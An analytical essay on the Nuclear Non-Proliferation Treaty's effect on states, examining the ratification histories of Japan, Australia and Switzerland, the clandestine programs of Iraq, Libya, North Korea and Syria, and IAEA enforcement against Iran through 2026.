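Eisaku Sato, Japan's prime minister from 1964 to 1972, told President Johnson that if China had nuclear weapons, Japan should have them too. But in 1967 he publicly announced that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them on its territory. His government signed the NPT in 1970 but objected to its unequal terms and wanted inspections no more burdensome than Euratom's.

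In January 1972 Sato asked Nixon whether Japan should ratify. Nixon answered that it "might take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned", evidently meaning China, and then asked Sato to forget he had said it. Sato replied that all Japanese abhorred nuclear weapons and that only the question of inspections was holding up ratification. Kissinger told him a year later that Nixon's advice still stood and that he should ignore what other Americans said.

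In the two years after that conversation, Japan had not ratified, China had the bomb, and the American president had hinted that a little nuclear ambiguity would be useful. Yet there is no sign that Japan began a weapons program. This suggests that neither treaty obligations nor American pressure was holding back a government eager to build a bomb, though it can't show what Japan would have done without American protection. Potter reports a related finding by Etel Solingen that Japanese interest in nuclear weapons did not rise and fall with confidence in the American guarantee.

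A right-wing group in Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, and India's nuclear test emboldened it. A Japanese official who dealt with nuclear materials told the Americans that politicians were now openly calling for a nuclear option, which none would have done two months earlier. In June 1974 Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka said that ratification was under serious reconsideration.

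The treaty's opponents in Japan drew two further arguments from American policy. The United States was offering reactors and fuel to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified, so Japan apparently didn't need to join to secure its own supplies. Word had also spread that Nixon preferred Japan outside the treaty. The Japanese disarmament ambassador, Masahiro Nishibori, told American officials that the opponents relied largely on this. He thought even a low-key statement from President Ford in favor of ratification could be decisive.

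Ford and Kissinger therefore reversed Nixon's advice. In February 1975 the State Department told Japan's ambassador that Kissinger wanted ratification as soon as possible. Washington also tightened the terms it offered Egypt and Israel, and suppliers began coordinating their export rules. The historians James Cameron and Or Rabinowitz argue that American pressure played little part, since Kissinger advised Ford not to push Japan hard during Ford's visit to Tokyo. O'Mahoney answers that, besides correcting Nixon's advice, American officials tried to make Japan worry that its nuclear supplies depended on ratification. He thinks those supplies were Japan's main concern.

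The debate in Japan's parliament was partly about electricity. A government representative warned that the stricter rules since India's test would harm Japan's nuclear industry if the country stayed out of the treaty. Prime Minister Takeo Miki had promised President Ford to see ratification through, and Japan completed it on 8 June 1976, after two rounds of debate.

Japan had probably settled on restraint years before it ratified the treaty. Ratification took away the legal freedom to change course that the party's right wing wanted to keep. According to Potter, Rublee thinks the treaty changed officials' thinking in Japan, as she argues it did in Egypt. Her account seems more plausible for the decades after 1976 than for the decision to join. Japan kept its nuclear latency after joining, but under inspection.

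The Italian and Japanese cases also expose a weakness in the statistical evidence. Fuhrmann found in 2009 that NPT membership did not make a state more likely to receive civilian nuclear technology, which seems to suggest that suppliers didn't care who joined. But O'Mahoney suggests that countries afraid of losing supplies joined before suppliers had to refuse them anything. In that case, the data would contain few refusals even if the threat worked.

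### Australia

Australia went further toward a bomb than Italy or Japan in these years, although its prime ministers disagreed about whether it should have one. *Surprise Down Under* (Walsh 1997) describes how Australia's military tried to buy British nuclear bombs in the 1950s. British ministries were more willing to sell than the Australians realized, partly because they hoped to sell the bombers too. In 1961 Prime Minister Robert Menzies asked Britain to promise access to its weapons, or the data to make them, in return for Australia's support for a test ban.

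Hymans (2000), in *Isotopes and Identity*, doubts that Menzies wanted an Australian bomb. He thinks Menzies wanted a firmer British guarantee and feared that a national program would drive his allies away. Menzies dropped his request to Britain after the Soviet Union resumed testing and the test ban talks stalled, and he didn't repeat it when Australia joined the partial test ban in 1963.

After China's 1964 nuclear test, the Australian cabinet ordered a study of what a nuclear weapons program would cost. In 1966 the United States asked Australia to accept IAEA inspectors at its research reactors. Some ministers would have preferred to close a reactor, and the cabinet agreed only after defense officials assured it that inspections would not directly affect a weapons program.

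John Gorton, who became prime minister in 1968, wanted a bomb. His main ally was Philip Baxter, head of the atomic energy commission. Officials estimated that one program could produce enough plutonium for 30 bombs a year within seven to ten years, at a cost of 144 million Australian dollars. In 1969 Gorton proposed a nuclear power station at Jervis Bay, on the coast of New South Wales. He presented it as an economic project but admitted thirty years later that it could also have helped to make a bomb.

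Gorton's allies objected that the NPT would let foreign inspectors into Australian life and that Australia needed a way to counter China. The foreign ministry replied that the treaty would restrain neighbors such as Indonesia and preserve ties with Washington. During the 1969 election campaign Gorton said he would not sign without major changes, but four months later he announced that Australia would sign. Walsh thinks the Japanese and West German signatures helped, because they left Australia isolated. Signing before the treaty took effect also kept the nuclear option open, since it imposed no obligations until ratification. Gorton said publicly that signing did not mean Australia would ratify.

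Gorton's party removed him in 1971. His successor, William McMahon, shelved the Jervis Bay reactor, citing its cost and the NPT. Gorton had meant his signature to leave Australia free, but it helped to stop the project that would have given the country plutonium. McMahon still did not ratify the treaty, and Baxter pursued an enrichment plant with France. Australian technicians visited the French military enrichment plant three times in 1971 and 1972, and Baxter calculated in his notes how many bombs such a plant could supply.

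The Labor Party won the election of December 1972 and ratified the treaty the following month. Prime Minister Gough Whitlam canceled the reactor and removed Baxter from his advisory posts. Walsh calls ratification a turning point, and Australia's response to India's test in 1974 gives some support to this. China's test had led Australia to study a bomb program of its own, but after India's test, which unsettled Australian officials, the government only restated its support for nonproliferation.

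The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Australians feared China much more than India. Labor had also favored ratification for years, so joining the treaty didn't change the party's position. A better test came in 1975, when the Liberals, Gorton's party, returned to power under Malcolm Fraser. Some Liberals had talked about keeping a nuclear option, and India now had a nuclear explosive. Yet Fraser didn't reopen the question, and he imposed unusually strict inspection terms on buyers of Australian uranium.

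Hymans attributes this continuity to a change in how Australians saw their country. After Vietnam, their leaders became more confident of Australia's independence and less afraid of communist Asia, so the bomb lost its appeal. On this account, Fraser would have left the question closed even without the treaty. But the treaty would also have made the question harder to reopen, since he would have had to withdraw publicly or cheat. His decision alone doesn't show whether the treaty made a difference.

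Ratification recorded a policy Labor had already settled on, but it also closed off the nuclear weapons option that Prime Minister John Gorton had actively pursued only two years earlier. Among the five countries, Australia offers the clearest sign of how a treaty might constrain states, by making one government's choice harder for the next to undo. But Gorton never won over his cabinet, and his pro-bomb faction had lost power before Australia ratified.

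### Switzerland

In 1958 the Swiss government declared that the army should have the most effective weapons available, including nuclear ones, to protect the country's neutrality. Voters rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons in 1962. But Switzerland never moved from studying a bomb to building one, and a scandal in 1964 over the cost of new Mirage fighters made expensive weapons harder to justify.

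Swiss diplomats complained about the treaty's unequal obligations, its duration and the burden of inspections on industry. They also wanted assurance that other states capable of building nuclear weapons would join. Switzerland ratified nearly two years after West Germany and Italy, its two largest neighbors without nuclear weapons.

Switzerland had no alliance with the United States, so Washington couldn't threaten to withdraw protection from it. But it depended on foreign nuclear fuel, which exposed it to some of the same pressure as Italy and Japan. The bomb seems to have lost most of its appeal before ratification, mainly because of its cost, and by ratifying, Switzerland gave up an option it was no longer pursuing. The government still kept a small committee on nuclear weapons until 1988, eleven years after it ratified.

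## Weapons programs run by members of the treaty

West Germany, Italy, Japan, Australia and Switzerland were slow to join the treaty but kept to it, while some governments that joined more readily did not. Kaplow counts nine states that had a weapons program at some point while they belonged to the treaty. He takes most of his dates from Jo and Gartzke but adds Libya and Syria. Other researchers date several of the programs differently or leave them out.

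| Member | In the treaty from | Program, by Kaplow's dates | Where others differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1970 | 1967–1976 | Hymans counts no program |
| Iran | 1970 | 1974–1978 and from 1984 | Hymans starts it in 1985 |
| Iraq | 1970 | 1973–2002 | Hymans has 1982–1991 |
| Romania | 1970 | 1981–1989 | Hymans counts no program |
| Yugoslavia | 1970 | 1982–1987 | Hymans starts it in 1974 |
| Syria | 1970 | 2001–2007 | Hymans agrees |
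| South Korea | 1975 | 1971–1975 | Hymans has 1970–1978 |
| Libya | 1975 | 1970–2003 | Jo and Gartzke count no program |
| North Korea | 1985 | from 1982 | Hymans starts it in 1980 |

By Kaplow's dates, the number of members with weapons programs peaked at six between late 1985 and mid-1987. The six were Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Yugoslavia. Jo and Gartzke's list has no Libyan program and Hymans's has no Romanian one, so the count would be five by either list.

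Kaplow counts a member as a violator only while it is seeking nuclear weapons. The IAEA's board of governors makes a political decision about whether a state is legally in noncompliance, so the two classifications can differ. The board found Syria in noncompliance in 2011, four years after Syria's program ended in Kaplow's data. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had once secretly separated a little plutonium and enriched a little uranium. The board made no finding against it, and Kaplow's data show no program in those years either.

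Broader definitions of a weapons program produce longer lists of states. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) counts some 31 states, inside and outside the treaty, that at least explored a weapons program. One published summary of the paper says 17 of them launched one, and another says 16. Jo and Gartzke mention a 2002 list by Ariel Levite in which Algeria is still trying to get a bomb, and Canada, Norway and the Netherlands are among the states that tried and gave up.

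Romania's program in the 1980s included plutonium extraction facilities that the IAEA did not monitor, according to Jo and Gartzke. The government that replaced Nicolae Ceausescu in 1989 shut the program down.

### Iraq

Iraq belonged to the treaty from the day it took effect. In the 1970s it bought a research reactor, Osirak, from France. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, while it was under IAEA safeguards, because Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs.

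Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which uses material that became available only after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, argues that the 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor created the weapons program it was meant to prevent. According to a summary of her findings in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, Iraq's nuclear work in 1981 might have been useful for weapons later, but it was drifting, and the political push for a bomb was "inconsistent at best". After the strike, Iraq started a secret weapons program and had to take a slower and more difficult technical route. If she is right, Jo and Gartzke's start date of 1973 is eight years too early.

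Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it had started up, and the reactor would have been a poor route to a bomb. Its design was poorly suited to making weapons plutonium, and it would have depended on foreign fuel, which Iraq would probably have lost if caught misusing the reactor.

After 1981 Iraq tried to enrich uranium in secret. One of its main methods was a technique that the United States had used during the Second World War and then dropped as wasteful. It needed enormous amounts of electricity, but Iraq could make much of the machinery itself, without ordering equipment that would have revealed the program.

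CSIS, relying on NTI, says that in 1991 coalition forces found a complete weapon design and roughly 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The program was further from success than this suggests, because Iraq had bought the uranium abroad as reactor fuel instead of enriching it itself, and IAEA inspectors were tracking it. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began rushing to turn the fuel into a single bomb, but inspectors would probably have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit.

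CSIS also reports that experts thought Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. According to a seminar report by VCDNP (2017), a research center in Vienna, Braut-Hegghammer thinks the program could have succeeded during the 1990s if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait. Both estimates may be right, since making one bomb from diverted fuel would have been much quicker than producing a supply of uranium at home.

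Membership changed what Iraq could do at the sites it declared, but it didn't stop or expose the secret program. Clean inspection reports may even have helped Iraq by reassuring other governments. The program ended because Iraq lost a war it had started for unrelated reasons. The IAEA did more good afterwards, when its inspectors oversaw the destruction of Iraq's nuclear facilities.

### Libya

Libya ratified the treaty in 1975. By Kaplow's dates, Muammar Gaddafi's government had already been seeking a bomb for five years. Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) compares Libya's program with Iraq's, using archives, fieldwork and interviews with scientists and decision makers from both countries, according to a Wilson Center announcement of a talk she gave.

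Libya started with almost nothing, but the oil boom let it buy what it needed, according to the New York Review of Books' review of the book. It got a research reactor from the Soviet Union, and in the late 1990s it sought centrifuges and a weapon design from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, who had worked on Pakistan's bomb. But VCDNP reports that almost every Libyan initiative stalled soon after it began, mainly because the government couldn't find enough people to carry it out. Officials nevertheless believed at one point that they were only five years from a bomb.

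In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons program. President George W. Bush presented this as a result of the invasion of Iraq, but his administration exaggerated the war's role. Libya had also spent years trying to escape sanctions that other governments had imposed mainly over terrorism. Because the program was making little progress, Libya lost little by trading it away.

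Membership appears to have changed little for Libya. IAEA inspectors did not discover the program, and Libya would have been just as short of engineers outside the treaty. Membership may have made it harder to buy equipment openly, but Khan's network was willing to sell in secret. When Libya gave up the program, the IAEA could check that it was keeping its promise, which made the promise more valuable to the governments it was bargaining with.

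### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 because the Soviet Union wouldn't sell it power reactors otherwise. Three years earlier, South Korean intelligence had reported construction at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site. After joining, North Korea took more than six years to bring a safeguards agreement into force, far longer than the treaty allows. In that time it ran a reactor and extracted plutonium with no inspectors checking its records of nuclear material.

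When inspectors arrived in 1992, North Korea told them that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors took samples to check. Plutonium from a reactor contains an isotope that slowly turns into another element, americium. Extraction removes the existing americium, and more then builds up at a known rate, so the amount in a sample shows roughly how long ago the extraction took place. The samples pointed to several operations in different years. The waste also didn't match the plutonium that North Korea had shown them, so there was probably more.

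The IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it thought North Korea was hiding waste that would have shown how much plutonium the country had made. North Korea refused and in March 1993 gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. It also claimed that the IAEA was helping the United States uncover its military secrets. CSIS says few governments believed this claim, because inspectors had earned a reputation for independence by working in many other countries.

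Inspections worked much better in North Korea than in Iraq, partly because the IAEA had just learned from Iraq to ask whether a declaration was complete. American satellite pictures also helped inspectors identify the waste sites. The discovery led to the 1994 Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon while IAEA staff watched. The freeze lasted about eight years, though Jo and Gartzke note that North Korea kept up a substantial enriched uranium program. After the deal broke down, North Korea expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the treaty in 2003, extracted plutonium from its stored fuel, and tested a bomb in 2006.

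CSIS writes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. As far as anyone knows this is true, but it makes the treaty look more effective than it was in North Korea's case. American intelligence agencies judged in the 1990s that North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. If so, it made the plutonium as a member, before inspectors came. Membership and the discovery that followed probably delayed the North Korean arsenal by several years but did not prevent it.

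### Syria

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Deir ez-Zor province, in eastern Syria. Syria, a treaty member since 1970, had never declared the site, which became public only after the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Experts believe North Korea helped build it. President Bashar al-Assad's government cleared the site, denied any secret nuclear activity and obstructed the IAEA's investigation, according to Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*.

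In 2024, inspectors took samples at three places connected with the bombed site. Arms Control Today (2025) reports that one had many particles of processed natural uranium, some consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step in making reactor fuel. Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government gave the IAEA unrestricted access. In September 2026 the agency confirmed that the building had been a nuclear reactor under construction and said that Syria had resolved the outstanding questions, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The inspectors had also learned of tons of reactor fuel.

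To get a bomb from a reactor, a country still has to extract plutonium from the spent fuel and build a weapon. But Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had earlier said that some of Syria's activities were "probably related to nuclear weapons", according to iNFOnews.ca's *UN watchdog finds uranium traces at suspected Syrian former nuclear site*.

The IAEA missed a Syrian reactor that was almost complete, and Israel stopped the program by bombing it. Syria had no Additional Protocol, so inspectors had little access beyond the places it declared. Membership mattered more after the bombing, because Syria was still in the treaty and had to account for its nuclear material, a duty that Assad's successors inherited. *Syria*, Britain's statement to the IAEA board (Farrey 2026), describes the safeguards issues as outstanding for fifteen years. The inquiry was too slow to have stopped anyone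 from building a bomb, but it eventually established what Syria had done.

### Whether secrecy or bad management slowed the programs

If the need to hide slowed these programs, the treaty deserves some credit for their failure. Braut-Hegghammer mainly blames the way Iraq and Libya were run. According to VCDNP's summary of her argument, neither Saddam nor Gaddafi made the bomb his top priority, and both had weakened the institutions that could have built one. She thinks a dictator who rules through personal loyalty can still get a bomb if he has a capable state. Hymans puts more of the blame on interference by such rulers.

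Asmussen, in *Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer*, a Norwegian review of the book, notes that both programs were well funded and that both countries received international assistance, some of it from the IAEA, so a shortage of money or foreign help doesn't explain the failures. The two governments therefore received the help with peaceful nuclear energy that the treaty promises while they were trying to break their own commitment not to build nuclear weapons.

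Comparing secret work with work that didn't need hiding can help separate the effects of secrecy from those of bad management. In Libya both probably went badly, because a country with too few engineers will struggle to run either an open reactor or a secret centrifuge plant. Secrecy may have made things worse by keeping out foreign experts who could have told officials that a bomb was much more than five years away. But Libya would almost certainly have failed even without the treaty.

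Iraq is harder to judge. It had far more trained scientists, and Braut-Hegghammer finds that it was on the threshold of a bomb ten years after the Israeli attack, despite "gross inefficiencies". That is not very slow, since the three programs that succeeded after 1970 took an average of 17 years by Hymans's count. Iraq might have been faster with better management, or if it could have bought centrifuges openly, but it had no open weapons program to compare with the secret one.

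Even where secrecy did slow Iraq down, the treaty was only one reason for the secrecy. Israel had bombed a reactor that Iraq was building openly and had placed under safeguards, and would presumably have bombed a declared weapons plant too. Syria also had to hide from Israel. A government with such an enemy would have kept its program secret even outside the treaty. Under the treaty, it also had to deceive inspectors and wary exporters, which must have hindered its program, though nobody has measured how much.

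### Why a count of violators can't settle the question

This record can be read as evidence that the treaty does not bind a government determined to build a bomb. Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria all promised under the treaty not to seek nuclear weapons, and all broke that promise. A war stopped Iraq's program, a deal over sanctions stopped Libya's, and an air strike stopped Syria's. North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb.

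The other reading is that cheating was rare, slow and costly, and usually came to light. Kaplow counts only nine members with a weapons program, out of about 190, and only one of them got a bomb. This reading is also fair, but most members never wanted a bomb, so we can't infer much from his count about how many the treaty held back.

The claim that these programs usually came to light needs the same caution. Treaty inspectors supplied the decisive evidence against North Korea, but a war exposed most of Iraq's program, Israel found Syria's reactor, and a defector revealed Taiwan's program in 1988. Inspectors may deserve part of the credit for those discoveries, since inspections probably pushed programs into places where spies could find them. But any list of known violators includes only those that were discovered, so it would omit a member that started a secret program in the 1970s and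 quietly dropped it.

Even a complete count of violators can't measure the treaty's effect, because nine members could run weapons programs whether the treaty had restrained many others or none.

| | Members that would have a program without the treaty | Members the treaty holds back | Violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| World B | 30 | 21 | 9 |

Suppose two hypothetical worlds each have nine violators. In World A the treaty has done nothing, and in World B it has prevented 21 weapons programs. Someone who looked only at the violators could not tell the two worlds apart. CSIS calls the prevented programs "silent evidence", because a government that decides not to start a program leaves nothing to count. It may also prefer never to admit that it was tempted.

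A lower count of violators doesn't always mean the treaty worked better. If Libya and North Korea had never joined, there would be seven violators instead of nine, but the world would have had just as many weapons programs. Better inspections could also raise the count by finding programs that weaker ones would have missed.

Comparing the number of programs started with the number stopped doesn't avoid the problem. In 2005 the Carnegie Endowment wrote that more nations had given up weapons programs since the treaty took effect than had begun them. By Kaplow's dates, at least twelve states began one between 1970 and 2005 and about ten gave one up. Counting Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine would reverse the result, but they gave up warheads inherited from the Soviet Union and had never begun a program. Whichever count is used, a government that stopped its program may have done so because it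 ran out of money, lost a war or gained an ally.

Finding the treaty's effect would require identifying governments that wanted a bomb enough to start a program but didn't because of the treaty. Australia under Malcolm Fraser might be one, since some in his party had wanted to keep a nuclear option and he never reopened the question. But Australia would not appear on any list of violators, whether the treaty restrained Fraser or he had simply lost interest in the bomb.

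## The treaty as a legal basis for punishing violators

The NPT might also restrain its members by making violations easier to punish. It sets no penalties and never mentions noncompliance. But it obliges every non-nuclear member to accept inspections, and a government that breaks its inspection agreement can face sanctions that every UN member must enforce. India, Israel and Pakistan never took on that obligation. If members are punished more severely than those three were for similar conduct, and the treaty is the reason, then joining increases the harm a state suffers if it is discovered, which was C in the earlier model.

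### From an inspection to a sanction

The legal process has four steps:

1. Under Article III of the NPT, a non-nuclear member concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all its peaceful nuclear material.
2. If inspectors find noncompliance, Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute requires them to report it to the director general, who passes the report to the agency's board of 35 governments.
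3. The board decides whether noncompliance has occurred. If so, it calls on the state to correct it "forthwith" and "shall report" it to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
4. The Security Council can then act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. If it decides that there is a threat to peace, it can order sanctions that all UN members must carry out, or authorize force. That takes nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

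The IAEA's own penalties are mild. Its board can cut off the agency's help and ask for the return of materials, and the agency can suspend a state's membership privileges. A government determined to get a bomb could accept all of that, so serious punishment depends on the UN Security Council.

The model agreement lets the board act when inspectors can't confirm that all of a state's nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, as the safeguards specialist John Carlson (2022) explains in *IAEA safeguards*. The board doesn't have to prove that the state is making a bomb. The negotiators chose this wording because they doubted that inspectors would ever find conclusive proof. The board must give the state every reasonable chance to explain itself, and Carlson thinks it needs enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not. But he considers a refusal to cooperate sufficient grounds to act.

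A treaty member that keeps inspectors out of a nuclear plant breaks its agreement, whatever is going on inside. Israel, which never joined the treaty, keeps inspectors out of its reactor at Dimona without breaking any agreement. The obligation to admit inspectors is probably the most important thing the treaty adds to the law, because a refusal to admit them is much easier to prove than a weapons program.

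Carlson reads "shall report" as a duty, but the board has decided for itself when to report. It found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005 and reported the case to the Council in February 2006. After a second finding, in June 2025, it waited 15 months to report.

### The findings so far

The board has found six states in noncompliance.

| State | Finding | What it had done | Security Council's response |
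|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Ran a secret enrichment program | Had already ordered Iraq to disarm after the Gulf War |
| Romania | 1992 | Secretly extracted plutonium under Ceausescu | None; the new government had cooperated |
| North Korea | 1993 | Hid plutonium work and refused inspections | Urged it to comply; no nuclear sanctions until its 2006 test |
| Libya | 2004 | Ran a secret enrichment program | Welcomed its decision to give the program up |
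| Iran | 2005 and 2025 | Hid uranium work, then failed to explain uranium traces | Sanctions from 2006, lifted under a 2015 deal and restored in 2025 |
| Syria | 2011 | Built an undeclared reactor | None |

Iran is the only country whose UN sanctions resulted from a board finding. Iraq was already under sanctions for invading Kuwait, and North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the treaty years before the Council sanctioned it. Most findings have therefore led to no new punishment. Romania and Libya had changed course, so there was little point in punishing them.

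The board also made no finding against South Korea in 2004 or Egypt in 2005, although both had failed to declare nuclear work.

Carlson attributes both lapses to problems such as poor training and weak regulators, and the board accepted that neither state was diverting material. But the difference between such lapses and punishable violations is unclear, and *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* notes that Iran has exploited inconsistencies in how the agency reported its case and those of Libya, South Korea and Egypt. It probably also helped South Korea and Egypt that no powerful government wanted to punish them.

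### Iran from 2002 to 2015

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Building Natanz in secret was not clearly a violation, because the rules Iran had accepted required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. But inspectors then learned that Iran had imported uranium in 1991 without reporting it and had used some to test centrifuges, which did break its safeguards agreement.

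Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment while they negotiated. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the board took more than two years to reach a formal finding. The finding came in September 2005, after Iran had restarted part of its program. In February 2006 the board reported Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China voting in favor.

The Council then demanded more of Iran than the NPT requires. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), resolutions adopted between 2006 and 2010 required Iran to suspend enrichment, stop building a heavy-water reactor and ratify the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary for other members. Iran ignored most of these demands, and the Council imposed four rounds of sanctions, with Russia and China voting for each.

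The sanctions did not stop Iran's enrichment. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 and about 19,000 by 2013. American and European measures against Iran's oil and banks, which went well beyond what the Council had ordered, did the most economic damage. In the 2015 deal Iran accepted wider inspections and limits on enrichment, and the Council lifted its sanctions.

The exposure of Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 may have mattered more than the sanctions. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its work on weapon design in the fall of 2003, mainly because of the scrutiny that followed the exposure. The treaty contributed to that scrutiny, since the secret work was a scandal largely because Iran had promised to declare it. But the United States had invaded Iraq a few months before the halt, which must have worried Iran's leaders too.

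### What happened to states that never joined

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The Security Council condemned the tests and urged both countries to join the NPT, but it imposed no sanctions. The main punishment came from the United States, whose law required the president to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to any state that tested a bomb, apart from the five that the NPT allows to have one. The treaty thus helped define which states faced American penalties, including states that had never joined it.

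Congress allowed exceptions to those penalties within months, and President George W. Bush lifted most of what remained in September 2001, when he wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Earlier, while the Soviet army was in Afghanistan, American presidents had also kept aid flowing to Pakistan by certifying each year that it had no bomb. In 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify this, and most aid stopped.

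Israel has been punished even less. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council called on it to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. Israel did not do so and faced no penalty.

| State | Broke an NPT obligation? | Built a bomb? | UN nuclear sanctions | Main American response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Yes | No known bomb | From 2006 | Heavy, lasting sanctions |
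| India | No | Yes | None | Sanctions in 1998, mostly gone by 2001 |
| Pakistan | No | Yes | None | Aid cut in 1990, sanctions in 1998, mostly gone by 2001 |
| Israel | No | Yes | None | None |

Israel, India and Pakistan built bombs outside the treaty and were punished less than Iran, which was a member and did not build one. The treaty may not explain this difference, because the comparison has the same selection problem as the statistics. Israel was an American partner, Pakistan was useful to Washington and India was too large to isolate. Iran had been an American adversary since 1979, and Washington would surely have put pressure on it even if it had been outside the treaty. Miller's study of sanctions also found that American threats had much the same effect whether or not the study controlled for NPT membership.

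The obligation probably made more difference to Russia and China. Russia was building Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, China bought Iranian oil, and neither was eager to help Washington. They could more easily support a finding that Iran had broken its own agreement than an American accusation. Their votes obliged countries with no quarrel with Iran to enforce the sanctions.

Legally, though, the Council can punish a state that hasn't broken a treaty. It can call anything a threat to peace, and in 1998 it described the spread of nuclear weapons that way while condemning two states outside the NPT. A violation also doesn't guarantee punishment, since Russia and China opposed even reporting Syria's to the Council.

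### Iran since 2018

President Trump took the United States out of the 2015 deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the next year, and from 2021 it enriched some uranium to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. Meanwhile, inspectors had found uranium traces at places Iran had never declared, and Iran's explanations did not satisfy them.

On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in noncompliance. The resolution cites Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material (Saudi Gazette, quoting a BBC report). Eleven of the 35 governments abstained and two did not vote. The UK government (2025) noted that the resolution put off the report to the Security Council.

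Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, replied that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement. He and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran abandoned them in November after the board demanded an account of its uranium.

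UN sanctions had returned in the meantime, through a rule written for the 2015 deal. Any participant could complain to the Council that Iran was breaking the deal, and the old sanctions would come back after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later. Russia and China reject the move as invalid. The Council did not have to act on the board's new finding for the sanctions to return, but without the board's first finding there would have been no sanctions to restore.

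Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that Iran struck back at Israel and American bases and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war on 18 June, but the 60-day period for reaching a final agreement ended in August without one. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in early September.

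On 9 September the board finally reported Iran to the Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Murphy (2026) writes in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that Iran had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or accounted for its enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the 2025 strikes, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. In November the agency expressed "increasing concern" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never inspected, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

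The evidence of noncompliance was arguably stronger than in 2006, but the Council is less likely to act. Russia and China voted against the report this time and, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), joined Iran in claiming that it "lacks a legal basis". Iran's obligation had not changed since 2006, but Russia's relations with the West had collapsed, and the attacks on Iran gave Russia and China a new argument. This is the clearest sign that the legal route works only when the great powers are willing to use it.

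On 20 September a lawmaker, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, submitted an urgent bill to withdraw from the NPT, arguing that after two rounds of attacks membership brought Iran only harm. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, had just told Al Jazeera that the decision would depend on how Washington behaved. On 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee promised that parliament would quickly pass a bill once the state decided to leave, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. At about that time, Fakti.bg reported no sign that Iran had sent formal notice of withdrawal. On 1 December the speaker of parliament described the situation as "neither war nor peace", according to Global Times' *Iran to take action if US refrains from ending blockade, accepting conditions* (2026).

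### Two lessons from Iran

Because Iran had promised under the treaty to declare its nuclear material, other governments could treat its secret experiments as an offense and punish it. For several years even its friends agreed to sanctions. Iran has spent more than twenty years under suspicion and has no known bomb. A treaty member considering a secret program would have to expect something similar, at least if it had no protector on the Security Council.

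Many Iranian politicians draw the opposite lesson. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, told Sputnik Iran (2026) that Iran had met its obligations since 1970 and had still been attacked. Some lawmakers go further and claim that visits by Grossi and his inspectors helped Iran's enemies. Iran, Russia and China want attacks and threats to end before inspections fully resume, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*.

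The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach before anyone bombed it, so the claim that Iran kept its obligations is wrong. But the treaty did not protect Iran. The NPT contains no promise to defend members, and America's pledge not to use nuclear weapons against members in good standing doesn't cover conventional bombs. In 1981 Israel had also bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was under safeguards.

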